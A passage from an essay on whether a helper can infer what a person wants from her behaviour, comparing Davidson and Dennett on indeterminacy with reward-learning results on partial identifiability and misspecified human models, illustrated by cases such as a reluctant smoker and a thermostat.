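Other changes to the values we attribute to someone are harmless only while the odds stay the same. Suppose the woman takes the bus in a town where it is late half the time. She may value a punctual trip at 10 and a late one at 0, or the reverse, because she likes the extra time to read. The average is 5 either way, so she prefers the bus to a taxi worth 4. In a city where the bus is late one day in ten, the averages are 9 and 1, so a helper will book the bus on the first interpretation and a taxi on the second. *Invariance in Policy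 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Wherever the odds have changed, we can choose any average value for an action and find a goal that gives the action that value and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof assumes that people may care about an action's outcome as well as the action itself, which they plainly do. Watching the woman choose in the new city would show which of the two interpretations is right.

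| How the interpretations differ | Example | What changes for a helper |
|---|---|---|
| In scale | all utilities doubled | nothing |
| In rewards that cancel out | a gain on reaching the bridge and a cost on leaving it | nothing, if the discount factor is right |
| In outcomes with the same average | liking punctual buses or late ones | nothing at the old odds, perhaps a great deal at new ones |
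| In credences and utilities together | Karla as pessimist or optimist | decisions where its estimate of the risk falls between the two limits |
| In one desire and a habit that offsets it | the willing and the reluctant smoker | every decision about cigarettes |
| In a reversed goal and a reversed way of choosing | Armstrong and Mindermann's shopper who wants bad value | nearly every decision |

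### Are the rival interpretations like rival scales?

Davidson thought that the interpretations charity leaves open differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. We can test this by giving two interpreters the same information about the world and having each act for the person they have interpreted. Interpreters who use different scales will always do the same thing. So will those who disagree about reference in the way Davidson thought harmless. An interpreter who takes "Rome" to refer to a spot a hundred miles south of Rome will also take "travels to" to mean "travels to the place a hundred miles north of", and so will buy the person the same ticket as someone who reads both in the usual way.

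Karla's helpers fail the test, so Davidson's comparison is right about reference and about units of utility but wrong about credences and utilities taken together, unless charity rules out one of the two accounts of her. If charity rules out neither, a helper still has to choose between them.

Dennett was right that indeterminacy can matter, and the case for this is stronger than the one he made. He rejected Davidson's comparison because Brown and Jones bet against each other about what Ella will do. Karla's interpreters would never bet against each other about her behavior, but they still act differently on her behalf.

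Dennett's advice to choose between such interpretations on practical grounds is harder to accept. It suits a tobacconist deciding how many packets to stock, but the assistant can't follow it, because which choice works out better for the smoker depends on whether he wants to smoke. Dennett could answer that a friend may rely on her own view of what is good for him, since smoking is dangerous whatever he wants. That is often reasonable, but she is then no longer acting on an interpretation of his desires.

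### How accurate must a model of the person be?

Every model of a person is slightly wrong, and in the worst case a small error in the model leads to a large error in the goals inferred with it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that for any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model expects in every situation, but whose goals someone using the model would get badly wrong.

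The proof gives this person a bias towards exactly the actions that the learner recorded. Suppose the learner saw a woman set her thermostat to 20.37 degrees. She may want a cold house but, like other people who want one, have a bias towards choosing exactly 20.37. The bias covers so narrow a range that it hardly affects her behaviour overall, yet it leads the learner to conclude that she likes a temperature of about 20 degrees.

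Hong and colleagues think such biases are unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a further condition, the average squared error about a person's goals is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model of her behaviour. Roughly, the condition is that if an action starts to become less attractive as something else becomes more rewarding, further increases in that reward never make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. They admit that some simple navigation problems break the condition.

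Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic result. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the learner's model matched how people flew, the better the learner located the pad they were aiming for. The same pattern appeared with simulated players who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning the game.

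Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Utilities of 0.01 and −0.01 for an outcome are only 0.02 apart, but a helper would pursue the outcome given the first and avoid it given the second. The results are much worse if two sets of goals count as the same only when they rank every course of action alike. A model in which behaviour varies smoothly with goals, such as the Boltzmann model, then cannot guarantee even roughly correct goals if the person's behaviour departs from the model at all. An arbitrarily small error about her discount factor, or about the chances that her actions lead to various outcomes, can also leave the inferred goals almost unrelated to her real ones. The bridge example shows why, since a learner that used 0.90 instead of 0.89 could not rule out the extra reward of 4,500.

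These results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask whether anything guarantees that a learner avoids a bad error, while the experiments by Hong and colleagues show what usually happens when the learner has to find a single number. A learner that knows everything about the pilot's goals except where the pad is can't conclude that she wants to crash, but interpreting a person leaves far more open. Skalse and Abate suggest that a guarantee might be possible if the learner considered only some sets of goals, as long as the real ones were among them. Lewis's charity restricts the goals in this way when it rules out the interpretation that a woman values a bridge hundreds of times as much as her home. But it doesn't help with the smoker, because both accounts of him are ordinary.

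Misjudging what kind of mistakes someone makes can also lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan report in *Human irrationality* (2021) that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality reduced a learner's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she sees both and only slips at random concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. A person's mistakes may also change over time. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that account for people's errors assumed that their behaviour stayed fixed, so they do not suit someone who is still learning.

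### What a helper can do while the question is open

The helper can act only where the remaining interpretations agree. For Karla, this means telling the builders to rush if the risk is below 3 per cent and to wait if it is above 30 per cent. Between those figures the helper gives no advice, although the builders will still either rush or wait. This policy also requires some charity at the start. If the helper still takes seriously the interpretation that reverses all her goals, the interpretations will agree on hardly any action.

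The helper could also weight the interpretations by their probability. Suppose it thinks that Karla is equally likely to be a pessimist or an optimist, and that the risk of a collapse is 10 per cent. It then needs a common unit to compare what she gains from rushing if she is a pessimist with what she loses if she is an optimist.

| What counts as 1 on both interpretations | Gain from rushing if she is a pessimist | Loss from rushing if she is an optimist | Better choice at even odds |
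|---|---|---|---|
| the difference between on time and late | 0.67 | 2.13 | wait |
| the difference between on time and a collapse | 0.20 | 0.07 | rush |

Karla's choices don't favour either unit. Changing the scale is harmless if a helper relies on one interpretation, but not if it averages over several.

The helper can also look for more evidence, which takes time and may annoy the person it is meant to help. Skalse and Abate recommend combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data, checking the goals a program infers, and using methods that allow for errors in those goals. Christiano thinks inferring goals already works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple account of their errors is good enough. It is much less likely to work for designing a city.

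A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when someone's preferences are unclear, a machine should protect her ability to decide for herself, even if she ends up less satisfied. In the smoker's case, the machine would leave his cigarettes alone and order more when he asks. If he is a reluctant smoker, he would get no help with his craving.

The assistant could instead accept his orders in the evening, deliver them the next morning and let him cancel overnight. A willing smoker would lose an evening's smoking, and a reluctant one would have a chance to change his mind. If he cancelled most of his orders, that would be some evidence that he was reluctant. But adopting this rule means treating a willing smoker's lost evenings as less important than a reluctant smoker's relapses, and his purchases give the assistant no reason to do so.
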